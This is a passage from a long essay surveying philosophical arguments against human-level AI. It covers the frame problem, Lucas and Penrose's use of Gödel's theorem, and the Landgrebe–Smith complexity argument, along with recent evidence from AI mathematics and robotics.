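The trouble first appeared in logic in 1969, when John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were looking for a way to describe the effects of actions in formulas. Suppose that a robot keeps its knowledge as a list of sentences, and one rule is that after it moves a thing to a place, the thing is in that place. It moves a blue cup from the cupboard to the table. The rule does not imply that the cup is still blue, because it leaves open whether moving a thing changes its colour. The programmer can add a rule that it does not, but will then need similar rules for the cup's weight and shape, and for every other action. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that comes to nearly 100,000 rules about what the actions do not change.

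Logicians replaced these rules with the default assumption that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence that it changes it. This default has endless exceptions, such as moving the cup into a pot of paint, which does change its colour. Ordinary logic cannot express such a default, because in ordinary logic a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. Researchers eventually built logics that allow for exceptions, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, the technical problem is now more or less solved.

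Philosophers took up the wider problem of how the robot can tell what a change makes relevant. The encyclopedia's example is again a cup in a cupboard, this time with a spoon in the cup.

| Before the robot takes out the cup | Afterwards | Job for which it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The cup is in the cupboard | No longer true | Making tea, cleaning the cupboard |
| The spoon is in the cupboard | No longer true, because it was in the cup | Making tea, cleaning the cupboard |
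| The cup covers part of the shelf | No longer true | Cleaning the cupboard |
| The teapot is on the table | Still true | Making tea |
| The kitchen is at 20°C | Still true | Neither |

The robot could check every sentence on its list after every movement, but if the list held as many facts as a person knows, it would be far too long. Programmers usually made the robot update only the facts connected with its goal. This works for the cup but misses the spoon. It also doesn't specify which facts are connected with the goal, since the bare shelf matters to a robot that is cleaning but not to one that is making tea. A programmer could write more rules for what matters in each situation, but the robot would then have to recognise the situation, and to do that it would need a way to pick out the relevant features of the kitchen. Dreyfus called this a regress of contexts.

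Dennett illustrated the problem with three robots, each of which has to save its spare battery from a room where the battery and a time bomb are on the same wagon. The first robot pulls the wagon out without realising that the bomb is coming too. The second works out all the consequences of an action before acting, and the bomb goes off while it is still proving irrelevant ones, such as that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The third can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it saves no time because it has to consider each irrelevant one before adding it to a list of thousands to ignore.

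The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that the frame problem might defeat any computational account of thought, because nothing limits in advance what could be relevant to what. But Dennett pointed out that people can make a midnight sandwich and pour a beer without forgetting that the beer leaves the bottle, so some physical process must deal with the problem. He thought that AI deserved credit for discovering a puzzle about all intelligent beings. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, likewise defines it as the problem of explaining how any system could, without magic, respond to what is relevant when relevance depends on context.

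People also overlook things, so AI could match them even if it occasionally did the same. Fodor replied that this does not explain how a system determines when to stop looking. He is right that it leaves the human ability unexplained, but engineers need a machine that stops looking at roughly the right point, whether or not anyone can explain how it does so.

### What a body is for

Dreyfus thought that people avoid the regress because they never face a neutral list of facts. Someone who is thirsty, has hands and has grown up among cups sees at once what a cup is good for. Needs and emotions, which depend on a vulnerable body and a culture, make some things stand out.

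Embodied views of mind develop this idea. They hold that thinking depends on the body and its interactions with its surroundings, and is not something the brain does after receiving information from the senses. The enactive view, which Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch set out in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), goes further. On this view, an organism has to keep itself alive, so some things are good for it and others bad, and its cognition consists in dealing with the world according to what is good or bad for it. Sugar, for example, is good for a bacterium because it is food. A thermostat doesn't have to keep itself alive, so in this view nothing is good or bad for it, even if its owner prefers a certain temperature.

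A strict version of the enactive view makes life part of the definition of cognition, so it sets no limit on how well a machine could perform. A looser version says that only living things will be flexible enough to cope with an open world. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, reply that staying alive is just a long and difficult goal in a changing environment. All the intelligent beings we know of are organisms, but perhaps only because that goal was hard enough to require intelligence. A different goal, if hard enough, might also require a machine to be intelligent.

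Haugeland, writing about what it takes to understand language, summed up the complaint by saying that the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn". Readers can follow a story about a humiliated child partly because they have some standing of their own to lose. However, caring does at least two things for people, and a machine may need only a substitute for each. It keeps people working at a task, which an objective can do for a program. Deep Blue, for example, kept looking for good moves without caring whether it won. Caring also shows people what matters, and the question of whether a machine can find that out in another way is the frame problem again.

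Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, drew a related distinction between reckoning and judgment in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Reckoning is calculation with representations, which computers already do very well. Judgment is responsible thought that takes the world itself as its standard. Suppose a shop's stock system records forty loaves on a shelf that is plainly empty. A system that only reckons keeps planning with forty loaves, while a manager with judgment decides that the record is wrong. Part of this can be tested by giving a system bad data and seeing whether it detects the error. Smith also thought judgment requires a real commitment to getting things right, which such tests could not establish.

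### Fjelland's case against AGI

Fjelland revived Dreyfus's argument in 2020 and made it stronger, since he holds that AGI is impossible in principle. The main part of his case is about causes:

1. Human-like intelligence includes knowing what causes what.
2. Correlations are not enough for this. If A is correlated with B, then B is equally correlated with A, but an effect does not bring about its cause.
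3. To find out whether A causes B, someone has to change A and see what happens to B.
4. Computers cannot do this, because they have no bodies and are not in the world.
5. So computers will not have human-like intelligence.

His example of the third step is the doctor John Snow, who studied cholera in London around 1850. Households supplied by a company that drew its water from a polluted part of the Thames had 315 deaths per 10,000, while those supplied by another company had 37. This suggested that the water was the cause, and Snow tested the idea by having a suspect pump closed.

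The fourth step is the weak one. A program without a body can change A and watch B by showing two versions of a web page to different visitors and counting the sales. A robot can do so physically by pushing a cup. People also learn much of what they know about causes without intervening. Fjelland himself notes that researchers into smoking and lung cancer could not wait decades for an experiment, and had to compare people who had the disease with people who did not.

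Fjelland's idea of being in the world also includes growing up and belonging to a culture. He borrows a story from the writer Theodore Roszak about a skilled psychiatrist whose patients are terrified and suicidal, and keep getting worse whatever he does. The reader then learns that his office is in Buchenwald. No study of the patients' brains would have explained their condition, but that one sentence explains it even to readers who have never been in a concentration camp. Fjelland would say that they can use the sentence only because they have lived human lives. We can find out whether a machine could use it too by asking one.

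The machines he did question were weak. He asked a chatbot called Mitsuku whose hand he would be holding if he shook its hand. It replied that the question was dumb but could not explain why. Such failures show the limits of Mitsuku, but not necessarily those of later systems such as GPT-4.5, which passed Jones and Bergen's Turing test.

### What Dreyfus said about networks that learn

Dreyfus welcomed neural networks at first, because they showed how a system could have a skill without following rules about it. His example was NETtalk, a network that learned to read English aloud. It received seven characters at a time, together with the correct pronunciation of the middle one, and after many hours of training its speech was easy to understand. Researchers trained it several times from different random starting points and found no internal features that all the trained networks shared, so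 learning the skill apparently did not require finding one true theory of English spelling.

He then argued that networks face the problem of common sense in another form. A network has to treat new cases like the old ones they resemble, but any two things resemble each other in some way. He told a story about an army that trained a network to spot tanks among trees. It did well on pictures it had not seen before, but failed completely when the researchers took a fresh set. They had photographed the tanks on a sunny day and the empty forest on a cloudy one, and the network had learned to sort the pictures by the weather, which was a valid way to sort them but not the one the researchers wanted. Dreyfus gave no source, and the story may be a legend, but this kind of mistake is a real danger. He concluded that to generalise as people do, a network would have to share their sense of what matters.

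He considered reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and learns from rewards, a step in the right direction. A program had already taught itself backgammon by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and it played as well as a good human tournament player. But everyday life, unlike backgammon, has no fixed board or agreed score, and a learner would have to discover which features of a situation matter. He imagined a baseball manager choosing between two batters. One has the lower average overall, but a higher one in daytime games and a lower one against left-handed pitchers. More statistics would not help the manager decide which ones to go by. A program could record how every combination of features had worked out, but even 50 yes-or-no features give 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion.

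Dreyfus therefore thought researchers had two options. They could try to write down everything people understand by being human, which he considered hopeless, or they could build a learning machine whose needs and structure were human enough for it to generalise as people do, which seemed to him at least as unlikely to succeed. He did not claim to have proved either impossible. He allowed that engineers might one day copy the brain's mechanisms well enough to produce intelligence in restricted fields, but he expected little progress in the foreseeable future.

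The developers of language models have since taken a route he did not consider. They trained networks on an enormous amount of human writing, instead of writing common sense down or giving a machine human needs. What people write depends on what they find relevant. Recipe writers warn cooks that the handle of a pan may be hot, but hardly ever mention the pan's colour. A network that has never been burned might learn from this which facts about pans matter.

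Fjelland concedes part of this, accepting that AlphaGo, a program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, handled tacit knowledge. Go experts often cannot say more about a position than that it has "good shape", and the program learned from 150,000 human games and then from playing against earlier versions of itself. But Fjelland objects that Go is an idealised world with nothing outside the board. If he is right, the obstacle for networks is now that ordinary situations are open-ended, rather than that people cannot state what they know.

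### Tests in words and in kitchens

The frame problem began as a problem for systems that store sentences, and philosophers disagree about whether neural networks face it. Experimenters can still test whether a network keeps track of a change. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) restates the frame problem as plain-language questions and puts these to language models without giving the models worked examples.

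*ProRAC* (2025) presents a method in which a language model works through a list of actions step by step and uses the resulting situation to answer a question. The experimenters tried it with several models on three benchmarks, and DeepSeek-V3 did consistently well. They also sorted the models' mistakes. Sometimes a model lost track of an object's state, such as the cup being on the table, missed an indirect effect, such as the spoon moving with the cup, or ignored a condition in its instructions, such as taking the lid off before pouring the tea. These mistakes correspond to three old problems in AI, which *ProRAC* concludes are still difficult for language models.

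The errors support Dreyfus only slightly. Dennett's robots failed every time because of how they worked, while these models get many cases right and some wrong, as people do when they follow a long list of moves. The errors would be evidence of a lasting limit only if they were more common than human errors on the same questions and persisted in newer models.

Written tests also have a weakness that favours the machine. Anyone who writes "there is a spoon in the cup" has already picked out the spoon from countless other facts about the kitchen, so the model only has to work out what happens to it. A robot in an unfamiliar house would also have to notice that the spoon might matter.

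In 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence reported on a robot in that position. Its model, π0.5, takes in camera images and an instruction and controls a robot with wheels and arms. The developers trained it on about 400 hours of recordings of such robots doing housework in roughly 100 homes, but most of the training examples came from elsewhere, including other kinds of robot and the web. They then tested the robot in homes that were not in the training data, on jobs such as putting dishes in the sink and tidying a bedroom. It often succeeded, but it also made many mistakes.

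The company ran these tests itself, and a robot that sometimes clears a kitchen is well below the human standard. Still, Dreyfus had written that nobody had any idea how to get a network to generalise as people do, and using a household skill in an unfamiliar room is a modest example of such generalisation. The result is evidence against the idea that a machine would need human needs and a human childhood before it could do any work in a kitchen. It is not evidence against the weaker view that intelligence needs a body, because the robot has one.

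### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan argue that grounding matters for intelligence, rather than embodiment. They define grounding as a consistent causal connection between symbols and things outside them, and embodiment as presence in physical space. In their view, a program that reads and changes files is grounded but not embodied. They collect five established definitions of intelligence and argue that any system with four particular properties would satisfy them all.

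| Property | Does it need grounding? | Why they think it needs no body |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Yes, because symbols alone do not make one state better than another | A goal can concern a digital environment |
| Prediction | No | Language models predict text from its statistics |
| Understanding causes | Yes, because the system has to act and observe consistent results | Files and websites also respond to actions |
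| Learning from experience | Yes, because it needs feedback on which results are good | Programs have learned chess and Go by trial and error |

For example, they imagine a language model on a server that has to earn a set amount of money in a fixed time. It writes and sells small programs, compares how much each line of work earns, and shifts its effort to the most profitable one. A human partner moves the money and gets past the checks that websites use to keep bots out, but contributes no ideas.

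This example is a good answer to Fjelland's claim that computers cannot intervene. It is less convincing as a proof that such an agent is possible, because Ma and Narayanan suppose that someone has built it as well as it could be built. Still, believers in embodiment should be able to say at which point the agent would fail for lack of a body.

One candidate is physical intuition, the sense of how objects will move, fit and break. Ma and Narayanan argue that a system that operates in a digital environment can be intelligent without it. That may be true of intelligence as they define it, but AGI has to do almost all the cognitive tasks that people do. Dennett's example is working out how to get a piano upstairs. A person can do that from an armchair, so it is hard to dismiss as a bodily skill, and a system without physical intuition would do it badly. Ma and Narayanan think a machine could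 in principle learn physical intuition from images and sound, and they cite networks that learned about gravity from visual input. But they admit that having a body may be the only practical way to learn it.

If so, the experience has to come from some body, but not necessarily the system's own. Most of π0.5's training data came from outside the homes and robots it was meant for. After one robot has learned from dropping a thousand cups, developers can copy what it learned into a program that has never held one, which people cannot do for each other.

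## Gödel's theorem and human mathematical insight

The British philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that rules have limits even in mathematics, where rules work best. Both relied on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931, and both concluded that human mathematicians can recognise truths that no program can prove. Like Dreyfus's argument, which used examples from kitchens and children's stories, theirs is about what machines can do.

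### A true sentence without a proof

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof so exact that a computer could check whether a proof follows them. Peano arithmetic, for example, has axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers, and the principle that if 0 has a property, and the next number after any number with that property also has it, then every number has it. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. Gödel proved in his first incompleteness theorem that every consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statement about whole numbers unproved.

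Gödel began by giving every formula and every proof a number. A calculation can then show whether one number belongs to a proof of the formula that has another number, so the system can express claims about its own proofs as claims about numbers. Consider a formula with a blank in it:

*If you fill the blank in formula number ___ with that formula's own number, the resulting sentence has no proof.*

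Suppose this formula is number 5,000. (A real one would have a vastly longer number.) Filling its blank with 5,000 produces a sentence, G, about the result of filling the blank in formula 5,000 with 5,000. That result is G itself. So although G mentions only a number and a procedure, it amounts to the claim that G has no proof in the system.

G is the statement that the system has no proof of G. If the system did prove G, it could also confirm by calculation that such a proof exists, which would prove the denial of G and make the system inconsistent. A consistent system therefore has no proof of G, so G is true.

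Adding G to the axioms doesn't solve the problem, because the larger system has a Gödel sentence of its own. Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The logician Solomon Feferman explains in *Penrose's Gödelian argument* that Peano arithmetic can prove that G is equivalent to the statement that the system is consistent, so anyone who knows that one is true can work out that the other is too.

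### Lucas's argument

The best-known attempt to turn the theorem against machines comes from Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*. His argument has four steps:

1. A machine that works by definite rules corresponds to a formal system, and whatever it can produce as true is a theorem of that system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, it cannot produce the system's Gödel sentence as true.
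3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
4. So no machine can do everything that a human mind can do.

Lucas thought of his argument as a game. His opponent, who believes that the mind is a machine, has to name a particular machine, and Lucas answers with its Gödel sentence. If the opponent adds that sentence to the machine, Lucas answers with the new machine's Gödel sentence. He would answer a machine that kept adding Gödel sentences by a rule in the same way, because the system that includes the rule has a Gödel sentence too.

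Turing had already objected in 1950 that such a victory is over only one machine at a time, and that another machine might well give the right answer. Lucas replied that he didn't need to beat all machines at once, because a single thing that a mind can do and the machine cannot is enough to show that they are different. He accepted that the question the machine cannot answer is trivial, and he was not arguing that minds are superior.

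Lucas also allowed that a very complex construction might one day answer its Gödel question correctly. He said people would then have created a mind, which would no longer be a machine in his sense because nobody could explain its behavior from the workings of its parts. This concession hardly applies to present-day AI, however, since a program on an ordinary computer follows definite rules no matter how complex it is.

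### Knowing that a system is consistent

Most critics attack the third step. Gödel showed that G is true if the system is consistent. Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that a machine can prove this conditional statement as well as a person can. The machine cannot prove that the system is consistent. Lucas's argument therefore works only if, for any consistent machine his opponent names, people can tell that it is consistent.

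The philosopher Peter Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, shows how powerful a mind would have to be to always tell whether a formal system is consistent. Suppose we add the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. The new system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. The same holds for a simpler example, Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture were false, some even number would be a counterexample. This could be proved in Peano arithmetic by checking all the pairs of smaller primes, and the result would contradict the added axiom. So a person who could always tell whether a system was consistent could settle Goldbach's conjecture without looking for a proof. Nobody can do this, and to assume at the outset that an idealised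 human mind could is to assume that it surpasses every machine, which is what Lucas wants to prove.

Lucas saw the difficulty. He thought that people must take their own reasoning to be consistent to think at all, and that a machine that matched a mind would be consistent too. Hilary Putnam had suggested to him that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas answered that an inconsistent system can prove anything, even that 0 equals 1, whereas people who notice a contradiction withdraw part of what they said.

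Putnam returned to the argument in a 1995 review, *Shadows of the mind, by Roger Penrose*. He thought Lucas had confused the ordinary statement that mathematicians' methods are consistent with the enormously complicated mathematical statement that would result from writing those methods out as a formal system and applying Gödel's theorem to it. A mathematician may be confident of the first statement without knowing that the second has anything to do with her own reasoning.

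Putnam also questioned whether the theorem applies to people who make mistakes. Mathematicians contradict themselves and later correct their errors, so a program that simulated them would also have to withdraw some of its statements, and Gödel's theorem is not about such programs. Lucas had argued that any definite rules for adding and dropping axioms would produce another system with a Gödel sentence. But the theorem requires a mechanical way of listing everything the system proves. If a machine may withdraw any statement later, there may be no mechanical way of listing the statements it will never withdraw.

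Feferman shared some of Lucas's conclusion, in that he considered a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he thought Gödel's theorem did nothing to support this opinion. He observed that mathematicians find proofs by a mixture of rough reasoning, insight and inspiration, rather than by running through the consequences of fixed axioms until the one they want turns up. Only the finished proof is something a machine could check step by step. This is a good reason not to picture a mathematician as a formal system, but it isn't a reason to think that computers cannot do mathematics, because a neural network does not have to find proofs by running through the consequences of axioms either.

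### Penrose's arguments

Penrose took up Lucas's idea in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and developed it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). His critics accept his first conclusion, that mathematicians do not discover truths by following an algorithm that they can know to be sound (to lead only to truths). If they knew the algorithm was sound, they would also know that its Gödel sentence was true, which the algorithm could not prove.

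Mathematicians might still be following a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound. Penrose found this implausible. He pictured the algorithm as a list of axioms and rules, and argued that mathematicians could see that each one was correct, since they would hardly rely on a rule they found dubious.

Putnam replied that a program that simulated a mathematician's brain might fill a book the size of the New York telephone directory, so it would not be strange if people could not tell whether it proved only truths. Chalmers adds that some programs, such as neural networks, do not consist of axioms and rules of inference. Logicians can construct a set of axioms and rules with the same output as a network, but a single rule might be as complicated as the network itself.

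Near the end of the same part of the book is a second argument, which Chalmers considers much better. It does not require anyone to examine a program and see that it is sound. In the version that Penrose (1996) gave in reply to his critics, a mathematician reasons about a system F roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that F contains every method of proof that I could use. For short, "I am F".
2. My methods lead only to truths, so if I am F, then F is sound.
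3. Adding a true statement to a sound system leaves it sound. So if I am F, then F′, which is F together with the statement "I am F", is sound too.
4. So if I am F, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
5. I have just worked this out, but F′ cannot, because no sound system proves its own Gödel sentence.
6. So I am not F, and the same reasoning applies to any other system.

Chalmers found no obvious mistake here, but he came to think that the trouble lies in the second step, where the mathematician is certain of being sound. He showed that this certainty leads to a contradiction even without assuming that the mathematician is a machine. His argument uses a sentence S that amounts to "I do not believe S", and a reasoner who can do arithmetic and knows what she believes. If she believed S, she would also believe that she believed it, yet believing S would commit her to believing that she didn't.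 So she can work out that if her beliefs are consistent, she does not believe S. If she is certain that they are consistent, she concludes that she does not believe S. But that conclusion is S itself, so she now believes S and has contradicted herself.

If Chalmers is right, Penrose blamed the wrong assumption. The mathematician's certainty about her own soundness leads to the contradiction even without the assumption that she is a machine. She may be sound, but she cannot be certain of it in the way the argument requires.

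Penrose answered that the paradox disappears if the mathematician claims only that particular computations will never stop. A computer that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, for instance, will never stop if the conjecture is true. The sentence about belief isn't a claim of this kind, so the mathematician never has to judge it. This shows that a reasoner can trust itself within limits, but the rest of the argument may not work within them. According to the philosopher Stewart Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, the argument seems to need notions of truth and knowability that apply to every sentence, which would make its premises inconsistent. Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, found that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formal version of the argument.

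### Physics beyond computation

On Putnam's reading, Lucas thought his argument showed that the mind has little to do with the physics and chemistry of the brain. Penrose concluded instead that physical processes in the brain do something no computer can reproduce.

Quantum effects in the brain would not be enough for Penrose's argument. Campero and colleagues separate objections about what a system can compute from objections about its physical make-up, and a quantum process that a computer could simulate, however slowly, would raise only the second kind of objection. Penrose therefore needs new physics. He suggests that a future theory of quantum gravity will include a process that cannot be computed, and that this process takes place in microtubules, tiny tubes of protein inside cells. According to Putnam, Penrose admits that he cannot say how this would lead to a brain that does what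 computers cannot. Penrose maintains that he has strong reasons for his physics and biology apart from Gödel's theorem, but Chalmers thinks that someone who rejects the logical argument has little reason left to accept them.

### What Gödel thought the theorem showed

Gödel was more careful than Lucas or Penrose. He concluded that either the human mind surpasses every machine in mathematics, or some mathematical truths are beyond the reach of any human proof, or both. He believed the first and hoped someone would eventually prove it, but he did not claim to have done so. His results did not rule out a machine that produced exactly the mathematics that people can prove, though people could never be certain that everything it produced was correct. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised the same possibility in 1967 in an influential criticism of Lucas.

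Koellner examines this possibility in a formal framework with axioms for arithmetic, truth and what an idealised human mind can prove. He makes the idealised mind very powerful to give Lucas and Penrose every advantage. Gödel's either-or conclusion is provable in the framework. The logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson established what the framework implies about three claims that are easy to confuse.

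| Claim | Does it fit the axioms? |
|---|---|
| Some machine produces exactly the mathematics that the idealised mind can prove | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| The idealised mind knows that some machine does this | Yes (Carlson) |
| There is a particular machine that the idealised mind knows to be the one | No (Reinhardt) |

The difference between the last two claims is like the difference between knowing that some key on a ring opens a door and knowing which one does. Koellner suspects that Lucas and Penrose saw a good argument against the last claim and mistook it for an argument against the first.

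A sequel, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (Koellner 2018), examines Penrose's second argument in a richer framework, in which sentences about truth can apply to one another. The argument is invalid there too. The framework neither proves nor refutes the claim that a machine could match the idealised mind, so these results do not support certainty that the mind is a machine.

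### The task a machine must fail

Even if Lucas was right, the task his machine must fail is producing its own Gödel sentence as true while remaining consistent. Another machine could produce that sentence, and so could the same machine after someone added an axiom. Employers do not hire mathematicians for this task. If the machine was as complicated as a brain, no human mathematician could do it either, because she would first have to establish that a very long program was consistent.

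The mind that is supposed to win Lucas's game is idealised. Koellner's version knows every truth of elementary logic, and most of those have more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Putnam notes that applying Gödel's theorem requires imagining a mathematician who goes on proving theorems forever, which no real mathematician does. People have proved only finitely many theorems, and nothing in logic prevents a machine from producing all of them. A sound version of the argument would therefore show that no machine equals an ideal mathematician with unlimited time, but AGI only has to equal human beings.

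If Penrose is right that human mathematicians find proofs through an understanding that no computation can supply, programs might get stuck on problems that need new ideas. Gödel's theorem doesn't imply that they will, but researchers can test this by giving programs such problems.

### AI in research mathematics

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize. The problem is to determine whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that, according to OpenAI, the solution took 88 hours to develop and 17 more to formalise and verify. The formal version is in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

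On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they fall into 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation in which the model received roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI had expanded these evaluations because its existing mathematics benchmarks no longer distinguished its best systems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly all the results came from one AI agent answering a single prompt. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised treating this claim as unverified until others could use the model and repeat the results.

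About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Human readers must check the rest, and they soon found mistakes. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems the model had failed to solve. Without them, the 722 manuscripts are evidence that the model can solve some research problems, but they do not show how often it succeeds.

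A Lean proof shows that a conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms in the code, but a person still has to check that the code matches the paper. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, in which case the model may have found two different proofs.

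Independent checking of the other results has gone slowly. In late November, 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report, described the October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, as still unchecked. It also reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, and that researchers had since verified it. Because this report is second-hand and the problem is one of the most famous in mathematics, a cautious reader will wait for detailed assessments by other number theorists.

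Even if only the results that withstand checking count, they are strong evidence against the claim that programs get stuck wherever mathematics needs a new idea. They are weaker evidence about how much of the insight was the program's own. Alpöge and another mathematician, who had both been working on Navier–Stokes, accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which the company denied. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the reported Riemann proof in many ways a victory for human mathematics, because it builds on structures that people created. Human mathematicians build on such structures too, so this doesn't make the program's contribution less real.

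None of these results refutes Lucas. He accepted that people could build a machine to reproduce any particular piece of human thinking, and denied only that one machine could reproduce all of it. Lean is a formal system with a Gödel sentence that it cannot prove if it is consistent, and a program can prove a thousand deep theorems in Lean without contradicting Gödel's theorem. Failure would not have supported Lucas either. A program that could not prove the Riemann hypothesis might have needed more time or better training, and human mathematicians had also failed to prove it for more than 160 years.

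Feferman thought that understanding was the one part of mathematical thought that machines could not share with people, but some of the new proofs are hard for people to understand too. The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that the Hodge result had simplified his own work, but that he didn't know whether anybody yet understood the proof. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes results that Lean has checked, but that this is basically an appeal to authority, and he will not claim to know them until he has studied the proofs himself.

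## Complexity arguments against human-level AI

Two recent arguments against human-level AI treat the mind as a product of the physical brain, and one grants that thinking is computation. Neither depends on Penrose's view that people exceed computers because the brain uses physics that no computer can reproduce. One argument is that engineers can never obtain an adequate model of a mind. The other is that no realistic amount of time would be enough for them to find a program that behaves like a mind.

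### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith published *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* in 2022 and a second edition in 2025. They defend the book against its critics in a later paper, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026). They think AGI is impossible, not merely distant or difficult, for roughly these reasons:

1. Computers run algorithms, and an algorithm can reproduce a system's behaviour only if it implements an adequate mathematical model of that system.
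2. Human beings and their surroundings are complex systems.
3. Nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
4. So no computer will reproduce human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term. A complex system evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts and has no fixed set of possible states. Conversation is one of their examples, because each remark changes the context and may change what the speakers want. A gearbox with a thousand parts is complicated, but equations capture what it does, so it is what they call a logic system. They hold that no one can model the whole of a complex system, though they accept that people can model parts of one. They count language models as partial models that get syntax mostly right.

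### Ergodicity and a gamble

The formal part of the argument uses the idea of ergodicity. A process is ergodic, with respect to some quantity, if the average for one case over a long time equals the average over many cases at one time. Rolling a die is ergodic because one person who rolls it 6,000 times will get about the same average, 3.5, as 6,000 people who roll it once each.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. The average growth factor is

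½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

which looks like a gain of 5% a round. But a player who goes on for a long time wins about half the rounds, and one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical growth factor per round is therefore √0.9, or about 0.949, a loss of about 5%. For players who start with £100, the two averages soon move far apart.

| Rounds played | Average wealth of all players | Wealth of a player who wins half the rounds |
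|---|---|---|
| 2 | £110.25 | £90.00 |
| 10 | £162.89 | £59.05 |
| 100 | about £13,150 | £0.52 |

A few extremely lucky players hold most of the money after 100 rounds, so advice to a new player based on the average would be terrible.

The gamble is easy to model, however. Each growth factor takes one line of arithmetic, and a computer can simulate many players. Non-ergodicity therefore does not by itself prevent modelling, though people who use the wrong average will misjudge the gamble. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is far simpler than a real complex system, which they think lacks the recurring patterns that a model needs. Their argument rests mostly on this further claim, which is too strong as it stands. Human behaviour has many recurring patterns, such as answering greetings, queuing for buses and putting verbs where the language requires them. The question for AGI is whether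 a machine can get by on the patterns that do exist.

### Training data and the world afterwards

Developers judge a trained system by its average error on examples:

average error = (error on example 1 + … + error on example *n*) ÷ *n*

Developers use a system's error on known cases to estimate how well it will do on new ones. The estimate is reliable only if the new cases come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case turns up as often as it did before. Suppose a railway trains a system on ten years of ticket sales, and then an epidemic keeps everyone at home. The system's small error on the old sales would not predict its error on the new ones. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is always changing in this way, so no sample of it is ever adequate.

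Landgrebe and Smith are right that the statistical guarantee lapses when the distribution changes, but a system without a guarantee may still succeed. One that has learned to add will correctly add prices that no shop has charged before. People also face situations that differ from those they learned from. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond suitably to such situations without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. Since they are strict materialists, they must accept that at least one kind of physical system copes with a changing world. To show that computers never will, they must rely on the claim that nobody can model the brain.

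### Two replies from theory

Some people expect neural networks to succeed because of the universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik and two colleagues, proved that a network with a single layer of units between its input and output can approximate any continuous function (one without sudden jumps) as closely as desired, if the inputs stay within fixed bounds and the network has enough units. If intelligent behaviour is such a function, some network can approximate it.

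Landgrebe and Smith object that the theorem shows only that such a network exists, not that training on a finite amount of data will find it. This is correct, so the theorem counters the claim that networks cannot represent intelligent behaviour, but not the claim that they cannot learn it. Landgrebe and Smith also object that the theorem requires fixed bounds and a fixed function, whereas people's circumstances keep changing. The objection to a fixed function is weaker. A person's answer to "What's new?" changes daily, but a fixed function can produce these different answers if its input includes the day's events.

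The other reply starts from physics. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed what people now call the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, that a universal computing machine operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. Deutsch showed that an ordinary Turing machine cannot meet his strict standard for quantum systems, and described a universal quantum computer to do so. If the brain is a finitely realisable physical system, it follows that a quantum computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith give three answers:

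- The principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem, and present physics has only incomplete models of nature outside artificial or idealised settings.
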